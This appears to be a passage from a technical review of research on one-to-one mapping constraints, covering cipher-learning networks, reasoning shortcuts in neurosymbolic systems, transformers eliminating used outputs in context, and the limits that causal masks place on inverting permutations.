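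Shen and Smith emphasise that 1,500 ciphers are only 3.7 × 10⁻²⁴ of all possible ones, which makes the achievement look larger than it is, because different ciphers share letter pairings. There are 26 × 26 = 676 ways to pair a cipher letter with an original letter, and 1,500 random ciphers contain each pairing about 58 times. But missing pairings cannot explain the failures with smaller pools of ciphers, since even 100 random ciphers contain about 98 per cent of all pairings. The variety of whole mappings must have mattered, as it did in the experiments that trained networks on many small episodes.

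Shen and Smith ran this experiment only without the bijective output layer, so nobody knows whether the layer would lower the threshold. A built-in constraint might help most when training contains too few mappings for a network to learn what they have in common.

### Wrong meanings that satisfy every rule

In neurosymbolic systems, a one-to-one constraint can help determine what symbols mean. These systems combine a neural network that recognises things with logical rules about them. For example, a network may be trained to read handwritten digits using only the sum of each pair. It can satisfy every rule while giving some digits the wrong meaning, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

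Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, worked out when a one-to-one constraint removes these shortcuts. One of their examples, MNIST-Half, uses images of the digits 0 to 4 and four sums:

- 0 + 0 = 0
- 0 + 1 = 1
- 2 + 3 = 5
- 2 + 4 = 6

The sums make the network read images of 0 and 1 correctly. If it reads an image of 2 as the number x, it must read a 3 as 5 − x and a 4 as 6 − x. All the readings have to lie between 0 and 4, so x can only be 2, 3 or 4:

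| Image of 0 | Image of 1 | Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Image of 4 | One-to-one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | No, 3 occurs twice |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | No, 1 occurs twice |

Together, the sums and the one-to-one constraint leave only the correct meanings, even though no single sum determines what an image of 2 means.

In other cases the one-to-one constraint is not enough to determine the mapping. Suppose four images stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the network is given only that the first and last add up to 3, as do the middle two. One pair of images must then be 0 and 3, and the other 1 and 2. Either pair of images can be 0 and 3, and each pair has two possible orders within it, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 one-to-one assignments satisfy both sums. Labelling the second image as 1 also fixes the third, but the first and last could still be swapped.

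Shortcuts can remain possible even when the rules connect all the symbols. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each is one more than the previous symbol modulo 3. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are all one-to-one and satisfy the rules, though swapping two numbers in any of them would break a rule. A single labelled example is enough to determine all three symbols in this case.

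Takemura and colleagues then used a logic solver to count the wrong assignments in eight benchmark tasks.

| Task | Wrong assignments without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-XOR | 1 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR (scenes of objects) | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
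| BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA (driving) | at least 10,000 each | at least 10,000 each |

The constraint removed every shortcut in two of the eight tasks. The four tasks without handwritten digits used only two to eight artificial examples of each rule, so the full training data might rule out more assignments. The counts also cover every meaning the rules allow, whether or not a trained network would learn it.

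*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) reports fewer shortcuts with "one-to-one grounding", which connects each network output to its own statement in the logic program. This differs from the one-to-one constraint discussed in this section, because a network can still give two kinds of image the same meaning.

### When the mapping is not one-to-one

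A built-in constraint does harm when the true mapping breaks it. If A and B both go with red, the two entries in red's column can't add up to more than 1. The network does best by giving each a probability of 0.5, so its loss on the two pairs can't fall below 2 log 2, or about 1.4. An exact assignment at test time gets at least one of the pairs wrong, even though both were in the training data.

A one-to-one constraint can cause many errors when the true mapping is not one-to-one. A random function from 100 inputs to 100 outputs uses only about 63 different outputs on average. A permutation can be right for at most one input per output, so even the best one would get about 37 inputs wrong. An ordinary softmax network could learn all 100 pairs. The problem is easy to notice because the training loss stays high.

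In a homophonic cipher, for example, several symbols can stand for the same letter, which hides the letter frequencies. ALICE's averaging step would still suit this cipher, because each symbol stands for only one letter, but its bijective output layer would not. Takemura and colleagues also acknowledge that requiring a bijection excludes many practical cases.

A more flexible approach applies the constraint to each answer instead of building it into the network. Lee, Mehta and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Inference for Networks with Output Constraints*, measured how badly an answer broke a known rule, then adjusted the weights slightly to make that answer less likely. They repeated this until the network gave an acceptable answer or reached a step limit. A penalty kept the weights close to their trained values, and the original weights were restored before the next input.

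In one test, a network had to replace "az" with "aaa" and "bz" with "zb", so the output always needed three times as many a's as the input. The network learned its training strings perfectly but broke this rule on some longer ones. The adjustments corrected the number of a's in 65.2 per cent of those cases and raised accuracy on them from 75.2 to 82.4 per cent.

Lee and colleagues also tested constraints that were sometimes wrong, on the task of finding which phrases in a sentence belong to a verb. The network performed worse when a search method enforced these constraints than when it used none, but the gradual adjustments still improved its performance. They did not try a one-to-one rule, but adjusting the network gradually to follow one would require only a measure of how often an answer reuses an output. A designer could then limit the adjustments when the rule is uncertain, which would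 be a step towards the flexible bias that Gandhi and Lake wanted.

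## Eliminating used outputs from examples in the input, 2025 and 2026

A network without a built-in constraint can still apply the one-to-one rule to a new mapping if it has trained on many other mappings and its input includes some of the new mapping's pairs. Lake's network did this with four words and four colours, but it only had to fill in one missing colour each time. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Aggarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) used 20 symbols and compared its network's uncertainty before every answer with that of an ideal learner.

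### Twenty symbols and a new permutation each time

Each training sequence used a new random bijection from the 20 symbols to themselves. The network read one pair after another and had to predict each output before seeing it. If a sequence begins with 7 → 3, 12 → 18 and 5 → 9, and the next input is 16, an ideal learner assigns zero probability to 3, 18 and 9 and 1/17 to each of the other 17 symbols.

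Aggarwal and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible output. If n outputs are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n bits. An ideal learner that has seen k pairs and now receives a new input therefore has an entropy of

H(k) = log₂(20 − k).

| Pairs seen | Unused outputs | Ideal entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.32 |
| 1 | 19 | 4.25 |
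| 10 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 15 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 18 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 1 | 0 |

The paper describes the entropy as falling by one bit with each pair, which contradicts its own formula. The first pair removes only 0.07 bits, and the first ten together remove one bit. Only the nineteenth pair removes a full bit on its own. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers and a new colleague, gives the correct step size.

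### Four kinds of network

Aggarwal and colleagues trained each network on 150,000 batches of 64 sequences. At each position, they then averaged the absolute difference between the network's entropy and the ideal entropy over new bijections.

| Network | Mean error in bits |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 |
| LSTM | 0.009 |
| Mamba | 0.010 |
| Fully connected network | 1.85 |

Mamba is a newer recurrent network in which the current input determines what stays in memory. In a separate run, a transformer with 2.67 million weights reached an error of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new bijections.

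Entropy alone can't show that a network has eliminated the right outputs. After ten pairs, a network that spread its probability evenly over the ten used outputs would have the same entropy as one that spread it evenly over the ten unused ones. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore also measured the total variation distance between the transformer's distribution and the ideal one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of outputs. It was below 3 per cent, so the used outputs together received less than 3 per cent of the probability, which corresponds to an ME score above 0.97. Gandhi and Lake's networks, which learned a single mapping with the same kind of loss, gave most or all of the probability to used outputs.

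Theory predicts the transformer's success, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, because the ideal learner's probabilities give the lowest average cross-entropy over all the mappings. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, point out that a trained transformer only approximates this ideal in practice. The theory doesn't predict which networks can come close to it after limited training.

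### Why an LSTM is enough

To eliminate used outputs, a network has to remember only which outputs have appeared. Twenty memory values are enough, one for each output. Each value starts at 0 and changes to 1 when its output appears. If s_y is the value for output y, the ideal prediction for a new input is

p(y) = (1 − s_y) / (20 − Σ s),

where the sum runs over all 20 values. The size of this record stays the same however long the sequence is, so an LSTM can keep it in its internal state. It doesn't have to remember which input went with which output.

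The same LSTM failed on tasks that needed a different kind of memory. In recalling which of 64 targets went with a given cue, its accuracy was 0.5 per cent, while the transformer's was 100 per cent. It also failed to track a hidden state that changed over time. Elimination does not require attention, since the LSTM has none and still succeeded at it, although Aggarwal and colleagues present attention in their abstract as necessary for this kind of inference.

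The fully connected network's failure is less informative, because Aggarwal and colleagues describe the network in two incompatible ways. In one description it receives the whole preceding sequence at every step, and in the other it processes each position separately. A network that processes positions separately has no access to earlier pairs, so it can't eliminate any outputs. With access to the whole sequence, it could do so easily, since the number of times an output has appeared is a sum over positions. Even a single layer could lower an output's score in proportion to that sum, so the failure would be a problem of training.

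Some of the tests probably included repeated inputs, although the paper states that inputs never repeated. A network that ignores the earlier pairs has an entropy of 4.32 bits at every position. Its average error over 19 positions would be 1.11 bits if inputs never repeated. If each input came at random from all 20 symbols, so that many repeated, the average error would be 1.85 bits, exactly the reported figure. The paper also describes examples in which the transformer's entropy drops almost to zero when an earlier input appears again.

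When an input repeats, its correct output has already appeared, but a record of used outputs isn't enough to identify it. If the LSTM's test also included repeats, the LSTM must have stored the input-output pairs as well, so Aggarwal and colleagues' explanation of its success is incomplete.

### How the transformer eliminates outputs

Aggarwal and colleagues disabled parts of the transformer to find out how it worked. Removing any one of its six layers increased the error more than tenfold. One attention head in the first layer mattered far more than any other head in the model.

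They also examined the keys and queries that attention compares. In the first layer, the keys for different symbols were closer to perpendicular than random vectors of the same length. Their average absolute cosine similarity was 0.052, compared with 0.082 for the random vectors. In later layers, queries matched a smaller set of keys more closely. Attention patterns changed little between 100,000 and 150,000 training steps, but predictions near the end of each sequence, where few outputs remain, became more accurate.

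From this evidence they propose three stages. The first layer gives each hypothesis a separate direction, the middle layers suppress the hypotheses that the pairs rule out, and the last layers refine the probabilities. The measurements are compatible with this account but don't establish it. Later layers were trained on the output of earlier ones, so removing a layer could disrupt almost any computation. Also, attention can use only symbols that are in the sequence, and an unused output may not be there, so the focus on "feasible" hypotheses needs more explanation.

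In principle, eliminating used outputs for a new input doesn't require six layers. One attention head could attend equally to all the previous outputs and compute each symbol's share of them. The network could then subtract 200 times this share from the symbol's score. After 19 different outputs, each has a share of 1/19 and a score of about −10.5, while the unused output has a score of 0. The 19 used outputs would together receive a probability of about 0.0005. The trained transformer may use a more complicated method, especially if it also has to look up repeated inputs, but the error figures can be explained without one.

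### A habit of never repeating an output

A network that has learned only to avoid outputs that have already appeared would make perfect predictions whenever the input is new. It would not need to represent a mapping, and it would be just as confident if the mapping were not one-to-one. The transformer seems to have learned more than this, because its predictions had near-zero entropy exactly when the input was repeated and it could look up the answer. But every mapping was one-to-one, as in Lake's episodes, so the experiment can't show whether the network would stop excluding used outputs when they could recur.

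Aggarwal and colleagues argue that the network can't have memorised its answers because 20 symbols have 20! bijections, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, but this number doesn't rule out memorisation. The right prediction for a new input depends only on the set of used outputs, and there are far fewer of these sets. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten outputs from 20, and training included 9.6 million sequences, so the network could have seen a typical set of ten roughly 50 times. It still probably learned something simpler than a list of sets.

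A better test would mix bijections with random functions, in which any output can recur. Suppose that both kinds are equally common and inputs never repeat. After five pairs with different outputs, the probability that the mapping is a bijection is 0.63, and an ideal learner still gives the used outputs a combined probability of 0.09. After ten such pairs, these probabilities are 0.94 and 0.03. If two inputs then turn out to share an output, the ideal learner should immediately go back to giving every output a probability of 0.05, whereas a network that always excludes used outputs would continue to exclude them.

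The experiment also didn't include a symbol that was missing from training. Each of the 20 symbols was the correct output many times during training. If a twenty-first symbol had its own output unit but was never the correct output, training would have steadily lowered its score. Aggarwal and colleagues also didn't test a network trained on 20 symbols on a mapping with more than 20 symbols.

### Larger sets and stricter rules

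Dalal and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer could also recognise when a bijection follows a stricter rule. They trained separate networks on 8, 16, 32 and 64 symbols. Half of the training sequences came from a random bijection and half from a rotation, f(x) = x + c modulo n, where n is the number of symbols and c is a shift that changes between sequences.

With 16 symbols, one pair can't distinguish the two cases, because every pair fits some rotation. A second pair with the same shift favours a rotation by a factor of 15, which raises the probability of a rotation from 0.5 to 0.94. An ideal learner should then predict the output with that shift almost every time. If a later pair breaks the pattern, the learner should go back to choosing evenly among the unused outputs.

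The transformer learned to do this when the same token always stood for the same number, with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. When Dalal and colleagues renamed the numbers at random in each sequence and put the new order at the start of the input, the network failed to recognise rotations, with an error of 1.28 bits.

Even so, this failure provides the best evidence that elimination works with other numbers of symbols. The errors for 16, 32 and 64 symbols were 1.28, 1.84 and 2.30 bits. A learner that eliminates used outputs perfectly but never notices a rotation would have errors within 0.06 bits of these, if half of the test sequences were rotations, as in training. With 8 symbols, the network's error of 0.63 bits was about 0.1 bits lower than that learner's. Each network was trained on its own number of symbols, so the results don't show that a network trained on a small set can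 eliminate used outputs in a larger one.

The researchers then replaced rotations with a rule that doesn't depend on the order of the numbers. In a fixed-point-free involution, the symbols form pairs and each one maps to its partner, so if 3 maps to 9, then 9 maps to 3. A learner can spot these pairs by checking whether the current input has already appeared as an output. The transformer's error was 0.011 bits with fixed numbers and 0.009 bits with symbols whose roles changed in every sequence.

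| Rule to distinguish from a random bijection | Fixed meanings | New meanings in each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.12 bits | 1.28 bits |
| Involution | 0.011 bits | 0.009 bits |

Increasing the network from 2.8 million to 316 million weights barely improved its performance on renamed rotations, and the error remained at 1.17 bits. The error fell to 0.009 bits when Dalal and colleagues scrambled the names once and used the same scrambled names in every sequence. The network could therefore learn arithmetic on arbitrary symbols if the symbols kept their meanings. It couldn't learn to combine a new order with arithmetic, although a separate network learned to read the new order perfectly.

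Rotations and involutions are bijections, so excluding used outputs was always correct in these comparisons. Dalal and colleagues also tested polynomials, some of which give two inputs the same output. The networks failed to recognise polynomials of any degree from one to five, so this experiment doesn't show whether they can learn when outputs may repeat.

### Evidence from other groups

The follow-up shares two authors with the first paper, so it isn't an independent replication. Other groups have found related results. For example, Todd and colleagues gave a transformer operation tables that changed with every input, and it answered nearly all the questions that elimination could solve.

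Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on substitution ciphers. Each input used a new permutation of the 26 letters and alternated between the cipher letters and the original letters of an English text. The network therefore had the answers for all the earlier letters, whereas Shen and Smith's ALICE had only the enciphered text.

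Two simple programs served as baselines for the transformer. One stored the pairs it had seen and returned a space for an unknown cipher letter. The other combined elimination with letter frequencies by guessing the most common English letter not yet in use. The transformer was slightly more accurate than both. Its advantage could come from spelling, because the next letter of an English word can often be inferred from the letters before it.

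Random letters remove this clue. Korrapati and colleagues found that the transformer's accuracy on them remained very close to that of the two programs, although it needed more examples than with English. But accuracy is a poor test of elimination here. If m letters are still unused, the next letter is new with probability m/26, and a learner that eliminates has a 1/m chance of guessing it. Together these add

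(m/26) × (1/m) = 1/26,

or 3.8 percentage points, to the accuracy of looking up known pairs. A learner that guesses among all 26 letters gains m/26², which is 1.9 points when half the letters are unused. The difference between eliminating and not eliminating is then less than two points. The probabilities that the network gave to used letters would have been much more informative.

### Consistent word substitutions

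The networks in these experiments trained on thousands or millions of artificial mappings, but a general language model has to work out the mapping using what it learned from ordinary text. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ICL CIPHERS* by replacing tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes) in the input with unrelated ones, such as "love" with "today".

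In the consistent cipher, every occurrence of a word had the same replacement, and no two words shared one. In the random cipher, the same words were replaced, but each occurrence got a new replacement. Words could only be replaced by others of similar frequency. The model received some enciphered examples with their correct answers, followed by an enciphered question. Fang and colleagues chose examples containing the words that had been replaced in the question, so the model had a chance to learn what the replacements meant.

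Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative with 72.3 per cent accuracy under the consistent cipher and 64.7 per cent under the random cipher, given 20 examples and with 60 per cent of the vocabulary replaced. The table shows the advantage of the consistent cipher in percentage points for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Task | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | OLMo | Gemma 2 |
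|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative text) | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The advantage was reliable for identifying positive and negative texts but small or absent in most other tests. For Llama on Amazon reviews, it rose from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 points with 50. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was more accurate under both ciphers, but the gap between the ciphers remained similar. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also left the gap about the same.

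Fang and colleagues call the two ciphers bijective and non-bijective, but the comparison mainly tests consistency. The random cipher can replace the same word differently each time, so it isn't a mapping from words to words. A model could also benefit from consistency without recovering the original words. If "today" always replaces "love", "today" will appear mostly in positive reviews, and the model can connect it directly with the answer "positive".

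They also checked whether Llama's internal vectors just before a replaced word pointed more strongly to the original word or to the replacement. Under the consistent cipher, the replacement overtook the original as examples accumulated, which Fang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model was beginning to understand the cipher. But the replacement had also appeared many times in the input, and language models often predict words that appeared recently in their input. Under the random cipher, no replacement recurred in this way, so comparing the two ciphers doesn't show whether the model was deciphering or repeating recent words.

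### A many-to-one control

To test whether a model uses the one-to-one rule, the second cipher should be just as consistent as the first but let different words share a replacement. For example, "great" and "excellent" might both become "today" every time. Words that share a replacement should have similar meanings. If "great" and "awful" had the same replacement, the text would lose information the model needs, and the model's accuracy would fall whether or not it used the rule.

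The question should then ask for the replacement of a word that isn't in the examples and give a short list of options. A model that uses the one-to-one rule should exclude the replacements already taken in the first cipher, and should do this less when the examples contain shared replacements. The list has to be short because ruling out 30 words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands leaves almost as many choices as before. Fang and colleagues' test measured the accuracy of whole answers over a large vocabulary, so it couldn't have detected elimination even with a better control.

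### Newer language models

Dalal and colleagues came closer to a direct test with five language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told each model that a function on the numbers 0 to 15 was a bijection, so the model only had to apply that rule. They then gave it up to seven input-output pairs and asked for another output. The functions were involutions or random bijections, and each question had only one possible answer if the function was an involution.

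The models' average entropy errors ranged from 0.55 bits for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.07 bits for GPT-4o mini. Dalal and colleagues could see only the five most probable answers from the OpenAI models and took 20 samples from each of the others. Small samples make a model look too certain, so even an ideal learner choosing evenly among twelve unused numbers would appear to have an error of about 0.4 bits with 20 samples. The results therefore don't show how well the models eliminated used outputs.

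When Dalal and colleagues asked three of the models to reason step by step, GPT-4o's written reasoning correctly limited the answer to the remaining numbers, but it didn't identify the involution, and the model guessed. Accuracy was 9.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 7.5 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 6.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the questions came after zero to seven pairs, as in the main test, perfect elimination followed by guessing would give about 8 per cent, and guessing among all 16 numbers would give 6 per cent. These scores are too close together to distinguish the two strategies.

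Models from 2026 have performed well on harder cipher problems. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 broke 85.7 per cent of the first-tier tasks and GPT-5.5 broke 75.5 per cent. The models worked as agents, and a task counted as broken if at least one of two attempts produced a working attack. The benchmark measures skill in cryptanalysis and doesn't test whether a model would assume an unstated one-to-one rule.

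*Rashid* (2026) reports a failure on a simpler kind of cipher, in which each letter is replaced according to a one-to-one mapping. It gave a language model enciphered text in an unidentified language and asked the model to guess the language and the type of cipher before deciphering the text. The model consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. A wrong guess about the language makes deciphering almost impossible even if the model assumes the mapping is one-to-one, so this isn't a clean test of the one-to-one rule either.

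### Undoing a known permutation

A one-to-one mapping also has an inverse, which recovers the input from the output. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proved that a simplified transformer can't perform one version of this task, even when its input contains the whole permutation.

The obstacle is the causal mask, which lets each position in a transformer use information only from itself and earlier positions. Most language models have this mask because they learn to predict the next word. Suppose the original list is red, blue, green, and the input gives the permutation 2, 3, 1 followed by the shuffled list:

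| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2 | 3 | 1 | blue | green | red |

The transformer has to write the original list in three consecutive positions of its internal vectors. Red comes first, so it has to be at position 4 or earlier to leave room for the other two colours. But red enters the input at position 6, and earlier positions can't receive information from there. Adding layers doesn't help, because the mask applies in every layer. The same problem arises for every permutation that changes the order, since at least one item has to move to an earlier place.

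Alur and colleagues proved that either of two changes removes the obstacle. The first is to remove the mask. If the matrix P represents the permutation and Y the original list, the shuffled list is PY. Multiplying it by the transpose of P restores the original, because PᵀP is the identity matrix:

Pᵀ(PY) = Y.

Two attention layers are enough to restore a shuffled list to its original order. The first copies the permutation to the list's positions, and the second uses it to move each item back to its place.

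The second change keeps the mask but adds blank "scratch tokens" after the list. In the example, three blanks would occupy positions 7 to 9. Each can use information from the first six positions, so the transformer can write red, blue and green there. Alur and colleagues suggest that the extra words a language model writes while reasoning may help partly by providing this kind of space.

To test the first change, they trained two-layer networks on lists of ten items, each made of ten random binary digits. With the mask, the squared error per item was about 2.5, which is what answering 0.5 for every digit would give. Without the mask, the error fell to 0.00015. They did not train a network with scratch tokens, so for that change they showed only that suitable weights exist. The theorem also covers transformers made only of attention layers, and it depends on how the input represents the permutation.

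The mask doesn't prevent elimination in Aggarwal and colleagues' task, because each question comes after the pairs that the network needs. A transformer can also rearrange a list despite the mask if the answer comes after the input. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), a two-layer transformer read 16 numbers and a new permutation, then wrote the numbers in the permuted order. Partway through training, it wrote the right numbers in the wrong order, and it later learned to order them correctly.
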